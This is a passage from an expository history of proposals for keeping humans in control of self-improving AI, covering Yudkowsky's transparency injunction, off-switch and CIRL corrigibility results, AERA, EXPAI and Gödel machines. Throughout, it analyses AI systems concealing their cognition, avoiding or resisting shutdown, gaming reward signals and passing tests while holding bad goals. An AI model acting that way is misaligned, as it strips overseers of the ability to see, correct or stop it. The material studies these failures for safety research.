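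Yudkowsky worked this out in detail for the "transparency injunction", which reads "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." The AI has reason to obey it because its programmers can't correct what they can't see. He called the correction process the "observe-compare-correct cycle". Something happens inside the AI, and data about it appears on a screen. The programmers use the data to work out what the AI currently believes Friendliness to be, compare that belief with their own better understanding, plan a change to bring the AI's belief closer to it, and make the change. The AI becomes Friendlier, which is what it wants. If it falsified the data, it would spoil every later step and defeat its own purpose.

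Unlike fixed code that blocked a list of known tricks, an AI that understood the cycle could also work out the injunction again if an accident deleted it, and could apply the rule to cases its programmers had never listed. For example, it wouldn't disable the interface they use to make changes or present accurate data in a misleading way.

Yudkowsky's outline of the cycle assumes that the programmers form a "correct" model of the AI and "correctly" predict what their change will do. Hibbard's complaint about undefined standards applies here, because the outline doesn't explain how anyone would know that the model was correct. In his 2003 reply, Yudkowsky wrote that a working theory would have to refer only to physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations the AI could perform.

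In the same reply, he wrote that he would still trust a programmer more than an "infant" Friendly AI, which would understand people's values and the real world no better than the programmer. In 2001 he had said that a young AI should object as strongly as it could to a decision it thought disastrous, and then go along with the decision.

Yudkowsky admitted that programmers could make a terrible mistake, in which case concealment might be the Friendly choice. But an AI might reason in exactly the same way whether it had found such a mistake or had gone wrong itself. So he asked what an AI should think about a future version of itself, knowing only that this version believes concealment is justified. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the future version's goals have failed, and that half of all failed versions would want to conceal something. Suppose also that one sound version in a thousand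 would have a good reason to do so. The probability that the future version has failed is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

If the odds are anything like this, the present AI should want a safeguard that defeats every attempt at concealment, including the few justified ones. An exception for cases where the future AI felt sure it was justified would let through most of the attempts the safeguard is meant to stop.

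Yudkowsky did not expect the injunction to last forever, and he could easily imagine wanting a far more intelligent AI to hide some of its actions from him. He suggested that the AI could ignore the injunction once it had transhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". As with the pause, people would rely on the AI's own estimate of its abilities.

### Whether the AI's agreement can be trusted

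An AI will agree to the record only if it already accepts that it may be flawed and that its programmers are better judges. But the programmers need the record partly to find out whether the AI really accepts this. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI, if asked about another AI like itself, would point out that the other was new and untested and would recommend safeguards. An AI with no bias in its own favour should reach the same conclusion when it looks at its own source code.

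This reply deals well with vanity but not with an error that both AIs share. Suppose a design mistake leads the first AI to believe that Friendliness means keeping people calm. When it examines the second AI and finds the same goal, it will count that in the second AI's favour. It may still recommend safeguards, but only against AIs that upset people. An outsider would see the mistake much more easily.

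Yudkowsky partly conceded this, writing that an AI that had lost its Friendliness probably wouldn't care about the injunction, and that one Friendly enough to follow it might not need it. He saw its main use as letting a sound AI and its programmers prepare for a later version that had gone wrong. The injunction can therefore protect people from an AI that starts well and fails later, but it offers little protection if the AI's goals were already wrong when it agreed.

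Later mathematical work supports part of his case. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by asking, and it gains whenever it judges that the plan could turn out either good or bad.

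To see why, suppose the robot believes a change to its own code has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. Asking a perfect judge is worth 8, because the judge will stop a bad change. If the judge is right with probability $q$, asking is worth

$$8q - 4(1-q) = 12q - 4,$$

which beats going ahead only when $q$ is above two thirds. A robot that is certain the change is good has no reason to consult anyone who sometimes makes mistakes. For a similar reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that learns the human's preferences from signals. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

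An AI can have a good reason to want a safeguard that restricts it, as Yudkowsky claimed. But this reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and it depends on the AI being uncertain about the right things.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the AI's goals contain an error it doesn't know about. In CIRL, the approach behind the off-switch game, an AI learns from people what they value. In Carey's example, the AI has the correct goals nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, a sign error makes a loss of 50 for the human look like a gain of 54. The outcome is harmful only half the time, so the harm occurs in 5% of games. That lowers the average result by 2.5, and since the human can't gain more than 2 in any game, the human loses overall.

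An off switch doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to obey it, because a faulty AI expects to gain by carrying on. When Carey hard-coded obedience, the human could achieve an average result of +0.9, but this failed once the AI could avoid the situation in which the switch worked. He then tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when its goals were correct. A reward equal to what it expected to earn otherwise worked if avoiding the switch left the AI slightly worse off, but failed if avoiding it left the AI slightly better off.

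Carey argued that shutdown systems should rely on something like one small module that people have verified, instead of the AI's entire set of goals. The full flight recorder comes closer to this than the cheap one, because engineers can inspect its wiring and storage without trusting the AI. But it covers only the machines they have attached it to, so an AI that could move some of its work to other machines would keep that work from being recorded, much as Carey's AI avoided the switch.

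*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of the standard criteria for accepting correction if the agent maximizes a single stream of reward and can shut down or tamper with that reward. The paper proposes separate safety goals that rank above the agent's task, so that success at the task can never outweigh them. In Yudkowsky's design, transparency was a subgoal that drew all its value from Friendliness. The proof may not apply directly to this design, since his AI was meant to treat its highest goals as uncertain and learn about them from people. But if the AI's idea of Friendliness were mistaken, a subgoal derived from it would probably fail too, while a separately ranked rule could survive.

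The idea that an AI should want its safeguards also appears on Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment. According to its *Non-adversarial principle* page, designers should first try to build an AI that wants its off switch to exist, and add barriers only as a fallback, like the containment shell of a nuclear power station, which nobody plans to need. The page calls how to build such an AI "a major open problem", because simple fixes tend to create new problems. For example, an AI that wants to have an off switch may still want nobody to press it.

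Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests, much like the 2001 reply, that an AI could imagine building another AI while knowing that it was itself prone to error, and ask how it would want that AI to behave. But the page doesn't assume an AI would be this humble by default. An AI with a simple form of uncertainty might average over the possibilities and act anyway, or learn what it could from its programmers and then ignore them. Because it is hard to test whether a general willingness to accept correction would survive a large gain in intelligence, the page also recommends specific safeguards, such as a suspend button.

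## 2002 to 2016: slow, supervised self-improvement in other AGI projects

Other people planning to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, also wanted humans to stay involved while it improved itself. They mostly relied on the system's teachers, its motives or how it tested its own changes, whereas controlled ascent relied on a limit that stops growth. One group built working software that modified itself in small steps, but it had only planned the human checks.

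### Public control of values and teachers

A week after his critique of the SIAI Guidelines, Hibbard answered a defender of the institute on the AGI and SL4 mailing lists. In that message, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he objected to any plan to make an AI safe by digging into its reflective thought. He believed that people who give a machine an intellect can't control what it thinks, but can control how accurately it models the world and what its base values are (the things it treats as good in themselves). He also wanted the teachers of young AIs to be well-adjusted people who were publicly monitored and given the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons.

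An outsider could carry out much of this oversight without reading the AI's code, because the main facts to check are what the system gets rewarded for and who teaches it. But those facts aren't enough to predict how it will behave later. Hibbard expected an AI to elaborate simple values as it learned, much as a baby's love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and grows into something far richer. He proposed simple measures of human happiness as the first values. His correspondent feared that such an AI might put tiny machines in people to keep them blissful. Hibbard replied that drugs don't make people happy in the long term and that an intelligent AI would learn this. That reply works only if the measure distinguishes drugged contentment from the ordinary kind. Otherwise, the AI will gain by drugging people however well it predicts the consequences.

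The correspondent also thought that in a seed AI "the AI becomes the programmer, the gatekeeper of modifications", because it would eventually choose values better than any person could. Hibbard agreed that AIs would design better AIs, and that their values might drift a little with each new design. To prevent a harmful drift, he wanted to keep people "in the loop". By this he meant that human happiness would remain the source of the AI's reward, so it would have no motive to build a successor that left people out. He didn't mean that a person would approve each design. His proposal resembles the goal-based version of Yudkowsky's pause, and it would fail in a similar way if the drift affected the reward itself.

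Hibbard's public agency was the more enforceable part of his plan. He compared its rules to those that stop powerful organizations from selling dangerous cars or polluting. He expected the dangerous AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, so inspectors would presumably have few sites to visit. He also pointed out that only a superintelligent AI could work out what Friendliness meant under the 2001 definition, so programmers would have to choose the values that guided the AI before it reached that point. Outside oversight has its best chance of working during that early period. The institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did, but the agency and the screening of teachers were only proposals.

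### Goertzel and Pitt's advice to improve in company

Goertzel, who took part in the same debate, suggested that much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how quickly superhuman AI would develop. According to Hibbard, Goertzel also held that nobody could guarantee that an AI's drifting values would always serve human interests.

He still held that view nine years later. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) proposed ways to improve the odds of a good outcome, without promising one. Both worked at the company Novamente, and most of their examples came from OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Their fourth proposal was that the early stages of recursive self-improvement should happen "relatively slowly and with rich human involvement".

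By this they meant mainly that an AGI should not modify itself in isolation. They presumed that it would be less likely to veer off in an unpredictable direction the more it interacted with humans and other AGIs while it changed. Its makers would therefore have to give it a strong built-in motivation to consult others about its self-modifications. Consultation takes time, so the system would improve more slowly than it could alone. They noted that this approach was almost the opposite of "AI boxing", in which people limit an AGI's contact with the world.

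The proposal lacks most of the parts of a gate. Goertzel and Pitt didn't say what event would trigger a consultation, how large a change would require one, or what should happen if the people consulted disagreed. An AGI could ask for opinions, hear strong objections, and make the change anyway. But real consultation would give people more information than they need for one of Yudkowsky's validations. To get useful advice, an AGI would have to explain what it wanted to change and why, which would help people understand the change.

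Some of their other proposals would give the AGI people to consult. In OpenCog's planned sandbox, human players would teach game characters by talking to them, rewarding or scolding them, and explaining why. Goertzel and Pitt also borrowed an idea from Steve Omohundro, another writer on AI risk, that a community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong. This would work better if the members could inspect each other's minds. OpenCog stored some knowledge as explicit logic and some in a form closer to a neural network. Its designers planned a mechanism called Psynese to translate one system's thoughts into another's terms, but hadn't yet implemented it. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community wouldn't protect against a member that went through a hard takeoff while its ethics shifted.

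In 2012, the motivation to consult was a design idea for a system capable of accelerating self-improvement. OpenCog was a long way from having that ability, and Goertzel and Pitt wrote that nobody had ever experimented with it. OpenCog's agents in virtual worlds had goals such as maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, which the developers had not chosen to promote friendliness.

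An open-source project also can't make other people keep a safeguard. Goertzel and Pitt favoured open development because many outside programmers could look for flaws, and because they distrusted small groups that claimed to know what was best for everyone. But they imagined two teams with separate copies of the OpenCog code, one of them in a hurry to launch a rapidly self-improving AGI. That team could delete the motivation to consult from its copy.

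### Why they wanted AGI sooner

Goertzel and Pitt's ninth proposal was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They admitted that this sounded odd next to advice to go slowly. They reasoned that computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same ideas would lead to slower progress in 2012 than in 2022, and slower in 2022 than in 2032. If serious work began early, researchers would have time at each stage to see what the systems did and revise both the designs and the ethical theory.

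A similar expectation had led Yudkowsky to recommend safeguards. Safeguards are compatible with an early start, but starting early helps only if researchers use the extra time. Goertzel and Pitt themselves complained that AGI ethics got little attention from funders or individual researchers. An early start could also shorten that time, because a half-finished AGI that was good at programming would speed up the work on its successors. And a program written in 2012 doesn't stay slow, since anyone can run it on 2022 hardware.

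They had little hope that governments would slow AGI development. They thought a convincing demonstration of near-human AGI, which they called an "AGI Sputnik" moment, would make the benefits so obvious that some countries would keep developing it whatever others did. Before then, officials would have no clear test for telling AGI research from ordinary AI. A ban that many countries violated could be worse than none, because it might move the work to places where people cared less about safety. These are reasonable objections to a ban, but they count for less against Hibbard's agency, which would monitor and regulate AGI projects while they continued.

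As an alternative, Goertzel and Pitt considered an "AGI Nanny", a system with at least human-level intelligence and the power to police the world, but no inclination to modify itself radically. It would forcibly prevent anyone from creating highly advanced AGI until people understood it well enough, and would then give up control. They saw no reason in principle why it couldn't succeed, but they didn't know how it could come to power ethically or what people could do if it misbehaved.

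Cortese, an affiliate scholar of the institute that published Goertzel and Pitt's article, proposed a different condition for continuing. His AGI would regard raising human intelligence as a necessary step between rounds of self-improvement, so that people and AGI stayed roughly equal. The reviewers would then improve along with the system they reviewed. This would slow self-improvement greatly if enhancing people's intelligence took years. But like the motivation to consult, the condition would hold only as long as the AGI kept seeing the step as necessary.

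### Small changes on trial

A European group had meanwhile built a system that modified itself. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) described AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. It starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers and grows by adding and deleting small pieces of executable knowledge called models. Each model links two patterns. If the first occurs, the model predicts the second. If the second is one of the system's goals, the model makes the first a subgoal.

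AERA scores every model by its record. If a model has made $e$ predictions and $e^{+}$ of them were correct, its reliability is

$$R = \frac{e^{+}}{e + 1}.$$

The extra 1 in the denominator lowers the scores of models with few attempts. A model that has been right once in one attempt scores 0.5, while one that has been right 90 times in 100 scores 0.89. AERA runs reliable models more often, deactivates those that fall below a threshold, and eventually deletes the worst. It also multiplies reliabilities along a chain of reasoning, so a prediction that depends on three models with scores of 0.9 each gets a likelihood of about 0.73.

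Nivel and colleagues illustrate this with a system learning which bus goes to Reykjavik University. It sees two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, and then sees a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere. At first it stores a condition for each bus. After the second success it adds a more general condition, that any yellow number 19 will do, which starts with a reliability of 2/3. If licence plates don't matter, the conditions that mention them will do relatively badly and AERA will drop them. A person could read each of these steps, and none would do much damage if it were wrong. The group kept models small partly because adding or replacing a small one has less effect on the rest of the system.

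A deployed AERA system could learn thousands of models, which it adds and deletes as a side effect of running normally. It also works out how to do a task anew each time, even one it has done many times before. A programmer therefore has no natural moment to approve a change. AERA keeps or discards models based only on how well they predict what it experiences, so an accurate model of how to mislead the system's owner would score highly.

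AERA's designers control the system through parts that it never rewrites. They write its top-level goals, some of which can be constraints, and the program that runs its models. They also exclude the management of its motivations from rewriting, because otherwise the system might break their constraints. Lenat had protected Eurisko in much the same way. But this protection is incomplete. A goal such as "keep operating successfully" isn't directly observable, so the designers supply an observable sign of success, such as a reward from the owner. A system could learn to get the reward without doing what the owner wanted, and without changing its protected goals. AERA's models can also issue commands that change the reliability threshold, so the system can adjust the standard that its own changes must meet.

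Nivel and colleagues wanted AERA to work for long periods without its designers once it had left the lab. They wrote that an outside operator could not control it directly and could only give it instructions, which it would judge based on what it knew. They implemented the trial of small changes in a working prototype, which learned to hold real-time dialogue with people by observing them. The design did not include a step for human approval.

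### Tests between lessons

Three members of the group, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, then developed the idea into a safety proposal in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, a paper in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (2016), edited by Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel. They complained that researchers studying self-improvement usually asked whether an agent could prove a proposed change beneficial and safe, but ignored where the change came from. They also doubted that proofs deserved so much trust, because a proof holds only under its assumptions, and assumptions about the real world are always idealized. They called their alternative experience-based AI, or EXPAI.

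In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk with the same title as the 2013 report, Steunebrink (2017) said that a self-modification must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. He named AERA as an existing implementation. Under these rules, the old way of doing something stays in place while the new one is on trial, so undoing a change means removing an addition. Nobody has to prove anything about a change beforehand, because the evidence that it is an improvement comes from its track record.

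Such a record is good at exposing faults that show up often. Suppose a change causes a serious accident once in 10,000 uses. The chance that it gets through its first 1,000 uses without one is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.90,$$

so it will probably look harmless when the system comes to rely on it. Reverting the change afterwards restores the code but doesn't undo the accident.

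In EXPAI, people check the agent by teaching and testing it. Steunebrink told Davey (2016), in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, that his team was working out what to teach an agent, in what order, and how to test what it had understood. Depending on the results, the teachers would go on to the next lesson, repeat the last one, or start over. The tests control only when the agent's teaching advances, so thousands of small changes could occur between two tests without anyone seeing them. But the tests would show how the agent behaved when a situation put pressure on its constraints, which a list of edits might not. This control would be incomplete in a system like AERA, which never stops learning. If teachers withheld the next lesson, the agent would keep modifying itself from its other experiences unless they also switched it off.

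Steunebrink thought this arrangement could last only a limited time. He argued that a controller has to be at least as powerful as whatever it controls, so an AI that became much more powerful than people would have to control itself. Its ethical values would need to be stable before it could stop someone from pressing the off switch, by force or persuasion. He called this the "deadline of control". He gave no way to tell how close an agent was to the deadline, and a capable agent with bad values would have reason to do well on its tests until then.

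He also rejected a draft principle requiring self-modifying AI to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system", calling that approach wrong and unsafe. The draft came from a survey presented at the conference where he spoke. A revised version required strict safety and control measures, but he thought it still missed the main problem of getting an AI to understand how chains of actions and events lead to a violation of ethical constraints.

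The tests for that understanding didn't exist yet. In *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, Kumar (2016) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, listed a recommended grant of $196,650 for EXPAI. Steunebrink told Davey that much work remained on methods of teaching and testing. In the 2016 conference volume, Thórisson, Steunebrink and colleagues wrote that researchers still had no general theory of tasks for comparing tests or building new ones. Their worked example was a vehicle that has to travel eight units of distance over a frictionless surface within five seconds on a fixed supply of energy. An examiner can calculate exactly which uses of the accelerator will succeed, but nobody could calculate which responses would pass a test of whether an agent understood why it shouldn't deceive its teacher.

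### How a survey classed such proposals

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorted the field's ideas into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and internal designs meant to make it safe. Hibbard's agency is an action by society, a counter in fixed code is an external constraint, and a motivation to consult people is part of an internal design. EXPAI falls between external constraint and internal design, because the system tries out its own changes but teachers decide when its education can continue.

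Sotala and Yampolskiy stressed that they had no final answers, but they named the proposals they considered most promising. For the medium term, these were regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, AGIs that only answer questions, and deliberate weaknesses in an AGI's motivation. For the long term, they preferred AGIs that learn human values or have a human-like architecture. Neither list included slow or staged self-improvement as a separate proposal, although a regulator could require it.

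They also gave a reason to extend such a requirement beyond projects that set out to build a seed AI. An AGI might try to improve itself even if its designers never intended it to, because more capable systems are better at reaching almost any goal.

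## 2001 to 2015: can people review the changes fast enough, and understand them?

Human review of a self-improving program can fail because the program changes itself faster than people can check, or because people don't understand the changes they approve, even when they have enough time. Hiring more reviewers would help people keep up with the changes but do little to help them understand them.

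### Too many changes to read

The argument from speed has three premises:

- A person needs some minimum time to review a change.
- A program that gets better at improving itself makes changes at an increasing rate.
- Its makers can't add reviewers as quickly as the rate increases.

If all three are true, the program will eventually outrun its reviewers, however many there are at the start.

The program Yudkowsky imagined in 2001 made 1,000 improvements on an ordinary day. He didn't estimate how long they would take to read, because a validation didn't require anyone to read them. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, a day's changes would take about 83 hours, or a day's work for ten full-time reviewers. The 50,000 changes that would trigger the pause would take about 4,200 hours, or more than ten weeks for the same ten people.

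Now suppose the rate starts at 1,000 a day and doubles every 30 days, while a larger team can review 5,000 a day. The program overtakes the team when

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{t/30} = 5{,}000,$$

which gives $t = 30\log_2 5$, or about 70 days. In the following 30 days the program makes roughly 216,000 changes and the team reviews 150,000 of them. At five minutes a change, this team already has 52 people. Doubling it to 104 would postpone the problem by only 30 days.

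These calculations are only illustrations. A reviewer could judge an adjusted setting in seconds but might need weeks for a new method of inventing heuristics, and nobody had a seed AI whose doubling time they could measure. But if growth is exponential, the third premise is hard to avoid, because the project would have to keep doubling its staff of experts on a system that keeps changing.

### Holding the program to the reviewers' pace

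The argument depends on changes taking effect whether or not anyone has read them. Under a binding gate, every change needs approval, so the program in the example can never make more than 5,000 changes a day, and unread changes wait in a queue.

The gate also slows the growth of the queue. In the example, the rate doubles because each change makes the program better at finding others, and a change that nobody has approved can't do that. If each approved change helps as much as before, a program held to 5,000 changes a day will propose about 116 more each day than the day before. After 300 days at the limit, it will be proposing about 40,000 a day, whereas without a gate it would be making about five million.

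The program could submit its most valuable proposals first, so reviewers would not need to read all 40,000. But the program would then partly control what they saw.

The main drawback is therefore delay. By the end of those 300 days, the ungated program makes as many changes in one day as the gated one makes in almost three years.

Yampolskiy listed as an open question whether anyone could pause recursive self-improvement at any point, and for how long. Ideally, he wrote, a seed AI would improve itself up to a certain level of intelligence, then pause and wait for further instructions. Reviewers would then not have to check a large number of changes every day. But someone would have to measure the program's intelligence to know when to stop it, and he thought the science of testing for intelligence above the human range was at a very early stage. A limit well below the human level would avoid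 that problem.

### How fast the growth would be

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in late 2008 about how quickly an AI could improve itself. They used "foom" to mean a hard takeoff confined to one AI.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as still expecting the leap to take weeks or hours. Reviewing 50,000 changes in a week, at five minutes each, would require 25 people on duty at all times. If the leap took hours, a gate could still stop the program, but reviewers could read little before deciding whether to let it continue.

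Hanson argued from history that people use tools to make better tools, and that sometimes a group of tools improve one another especially quickly. These bursts usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a company, UberTool, that would keep its improvements to itself until it could dominate most industries, and asked what would make this plan believable.

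The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

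Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. He thought this and the curve of self-improvement explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Under the distinction he drew in 2002, Engelbart's team was capable only of weak self-improvement. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

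Yampolskiy collected further reasons to expect slow growth. A program that optimizes code might make itself 20% faster the first time it optimizes its own source code, 3% faster the second time, and soon no faster at all. He also reported a suggestion by J. Storrs Hall, another writer on self-improving AI, that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware than to compete with a company like Intel at making it. People could notice and block a hardware purchase far more easily than a change to a line of code.

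The debate was still unsettled in 2013, when Yudkowsky himself presented the returns on reinvested intelligence as open questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano later took up Hanson's side, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

If Yudkowsky was right, a gate on the leading project would cover nearly all the changes that mattered, but its reviewers would have very little time. If Hanson was right, reviewers would have years, but the improvements would come from thousands of people in many organizations, so a gate on one project would cover only a small share of them.

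### Rivals without a gate

A delay that would be harmless for a lone project can hurt one that has rivals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) worried that somebody would build an AI that could recursively improve itself but wasn't Friendly before a careful team could finish. He thought careless projects had the easier task. Growing computing power helps people who try designs blindly until one works, but he believed it didn't help at all with making an AI Friendly. A careful team that spent a year waiting for its reviewers would therefore give careless rivals another year to benefit from cheaper computing.

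Under this pressure, a team could cut each review from five minutes to one, so it probably wouldn't abolish its gate openly. In the earlier example, the shorter reviews would let the same staff keep up for another 70 days, and the records would still show that a person had approved every change.

Hanson wrote that the gap between competitors grows when early wins make later ones easier, and shrinks when information leaks or firms own shares in one another. If leaks are common, a gated project can copy much of what its rivals discover, though the copied code would have to pass through the gate too. Yudkowsky added two more conditions, binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky work and outside bodies that limit how much power one competitor can gain. He noted that the effectiveness of such bodies depends on how well they monitor competitors and how quickly they enforce the limits. If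 every project agreed to keep a gate, the reason to lift it would disappear, as long as each project could check that the others were complying.

The law might impose such an agreement. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, considered treaties that would treat seed AI like a weapon of mass destruction. He thought they would work less well than nuclear arms treaties, because developers who built a seed AI might become too powerful to punish. Inspectors would therefore have to find a forbidden project before it finished, which would be much easier if seed AIs needed computers as large as Hibbard expected.

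### When people no longer know the design

Even reviewers with unlimited time may approve changes they don't understand. The argument is that reviewers can't safely approve a change unless they know what it will do to the whole program, that nobody will know this after enough rewriting, and that tests can't replace this knowledge.

A team understands its initial design because it wrote it. Yampolskiy expected a recursively self-improving program to replace most of its source code from one generation to the next, in effect building a different system to pursue the same goals. A reviewer who had learned the design might find little of it left a few months later. Yampolskiy also thought the code would probably become so complex that people would find it difficult or impossible to analyse fully.

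Reviewers who understood each change on its own could still miss what the changes did together. For example, one edit might merge log entries that look alike, to save space, and a later edit might rewrite all error messages in a standard form, to make them easier to read. Each edit is sensible, but together they would make a hundred different faults look like one in the log. A thousand changes form 499,500 pairs, and checking each pair for five minutes would take a reviewer more than 41,000 hours, not counting combinations of three or more.

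Yampolskiy worried about a similar accumulation of bugs. A bug that doesn't hurt performance is very hard to detect, so it can pass from generation to generation like a biological mutation. Such bugs may build on one another until the program breaks down or evaluates its successors incorrectly. The second failure would be especially serious in a program that helps select its own changes, because it might approve changes that damage it further.

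Testing can reveal many of these faults but can't rule them out. MIRI (2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, quoted a warning that testing every state and input range of complex autonomous systems was becoming impossible. Engineers could say only that a system appeared safe after a given amount of testing. A program with 100 on-off settings has about $10^{30}$ possible states, and a million tests a second for a year would cover about $3 \times 10^{13}$ of them.

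Tests are even weaker evidence about goals because, as in EXPAI, a capable program with bad goals has reason to do well on them.

Cortese argued more generally that unpredictability is essential to superintelligence. He saw a contradiction in wanting a seed AI because it could have thoughts that people can't, while also demanding to understand and predict those thoughts accurately.

His argument works against predicting an AI's ideas but is weaker against checking them. Someone who couldn't find the factors of 8,051 can confirm in a minute that they are 83 and 97. Similarly, a reviewer who couldn't invent a new algorithm might still be able to verify that it gives the right answers. This works when people can state exactly what they want to check, but nobody could state exactly what it means for an AI to remain beneficial.

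### Explanations, readable code and samples

Reviewers could ask the AI to explain each change, which helps most when they can test the explanation. If the AI says a new routine makes searches 20% faster and affects nothing else, reviewers can install the routine on a copy of the AI, time the searches and compare the other outputs. They have no comparable test for a claim that a new way of forming goals will keep the AI Friendly.

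The AI may also be unable to explain its changes correctly. Yampolskiy pointed out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that a system complex enough to improve itself may likewise be too complex to understand itself. A program that could analyse itself completely at first might lose that ability as it grew. Even an honest AI would then give its reviewers wrong explanations.

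A stricter rule would reject any code that people can't follow. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, seems to make such a rule necessary, because it implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy noted that the theorem applies to arbitrary programs and that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid it. Reviewers could therefore insist on the kinds of code they know how to check.

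The AI would have to give up every improvement that it couldn't express in readable form, which would add to the delay. Readable code can also mislead reviewers. Virus writers already use self-modification to change how their programs look without changing what they do, and a capable AI could presumably write code that looked simple but did something reviewers didn't expect.

Reviewers might also try to keep part of the program constant. Yampolskiy asked whether some segments, such as the goals and the module that verifies changes, would have to survive every rewrite, like stretches of DNA that stay almost identical across related species. People could study a small fixed core far more thoroughly than the whole program. But like Yudkowsky in 2001, he expected that a program would remove the constraints people had built into it as it became smarter.

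Reviewing a random sample of the changes would reduce the work without any help from the AI. It is a good way to measure how often a program makes ordinary mistakes, but it would probably miss a single disastrous one. Reading a random 1% of 50,000 changes means reading 500, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each. If 500 of the changes share a fault, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only one change is harmful, the chance of finding it is 1%. If the harm comes from two changes acting together, the chance that both are in the sample is about one in 10,000.

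### Proof in place of reading

A mathematical proof could let people accept a change without reading it. If a proof shows that the new code keeps some property of the old code, reviewers need to trust only the axioms and the program that checks the proof.

In the draft chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) compared this to how engineers verify computer chips. People can see how a long proof should go, but they can't reliably check billions of steps. A theorem-proving program can handle the steps, but there are too many possible ways to continue for it to find a long proof by itself. Engineers therefore choose the intermediate results, one program fills in the steps between them, and a simpler program checks every step.

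Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might be able both to invent large changes to its own code and to verify them with extreme reliability, so that it might stay "knowably stable in its goals" through many self-modifications.

The reliability has to be extreme because small risks add up. If each change has one chance in a thousand of damaging the AI's goals, and the risks are independent, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 changes is

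$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

At 1,000 changes a day, the AI would probably have damaged goals by the end of its first day. If each change instead had a one-in-a-billion risk of damaging the goals, they would have a better than 99% chance of surviving ten years at that pace. Human reviewers miss things when they are tired, so they could hardly get the risk that low.

The comparison with chips is weakest at the start of the process. Engineers can write down exactly what a multiplication circuit must do before they prove that it works. To verify a Friendly AI, they would need an equally exact statement of what it means to be Friendly.

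### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, later one of the developers of EXPAI, produced the most complete design for a program with such a gate. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

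The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and what its makers know about its environment. They also define a utility function, which gives each situation a number for how desirable it is, such as the total reward the machine can expect to receive during the rest of its life.

The searcher tries out pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. It is looking for a proof that

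$$U(\text{rewrite now}) > U(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

When it finds one, the machine checks that enough time remains and then runs the rewrite, which can replace all of the software, including the searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality covers every better rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine won't accept a small gain now if the expected gain from waiting is larger. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine controlling a robot whose fridge is empty at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. The machine only has to prove that leaving now is better than staying to plan the best route to the supermarket.

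For the same reason, the proof for one rewrite also covers the rewrites that follow from it. The machine accepts a rewrite only if it is useful after taking into account all the later rewrites it makes possible. This answers the worry that harmless steps could add up to a harmful whole, provided that the utility function counts the harm.

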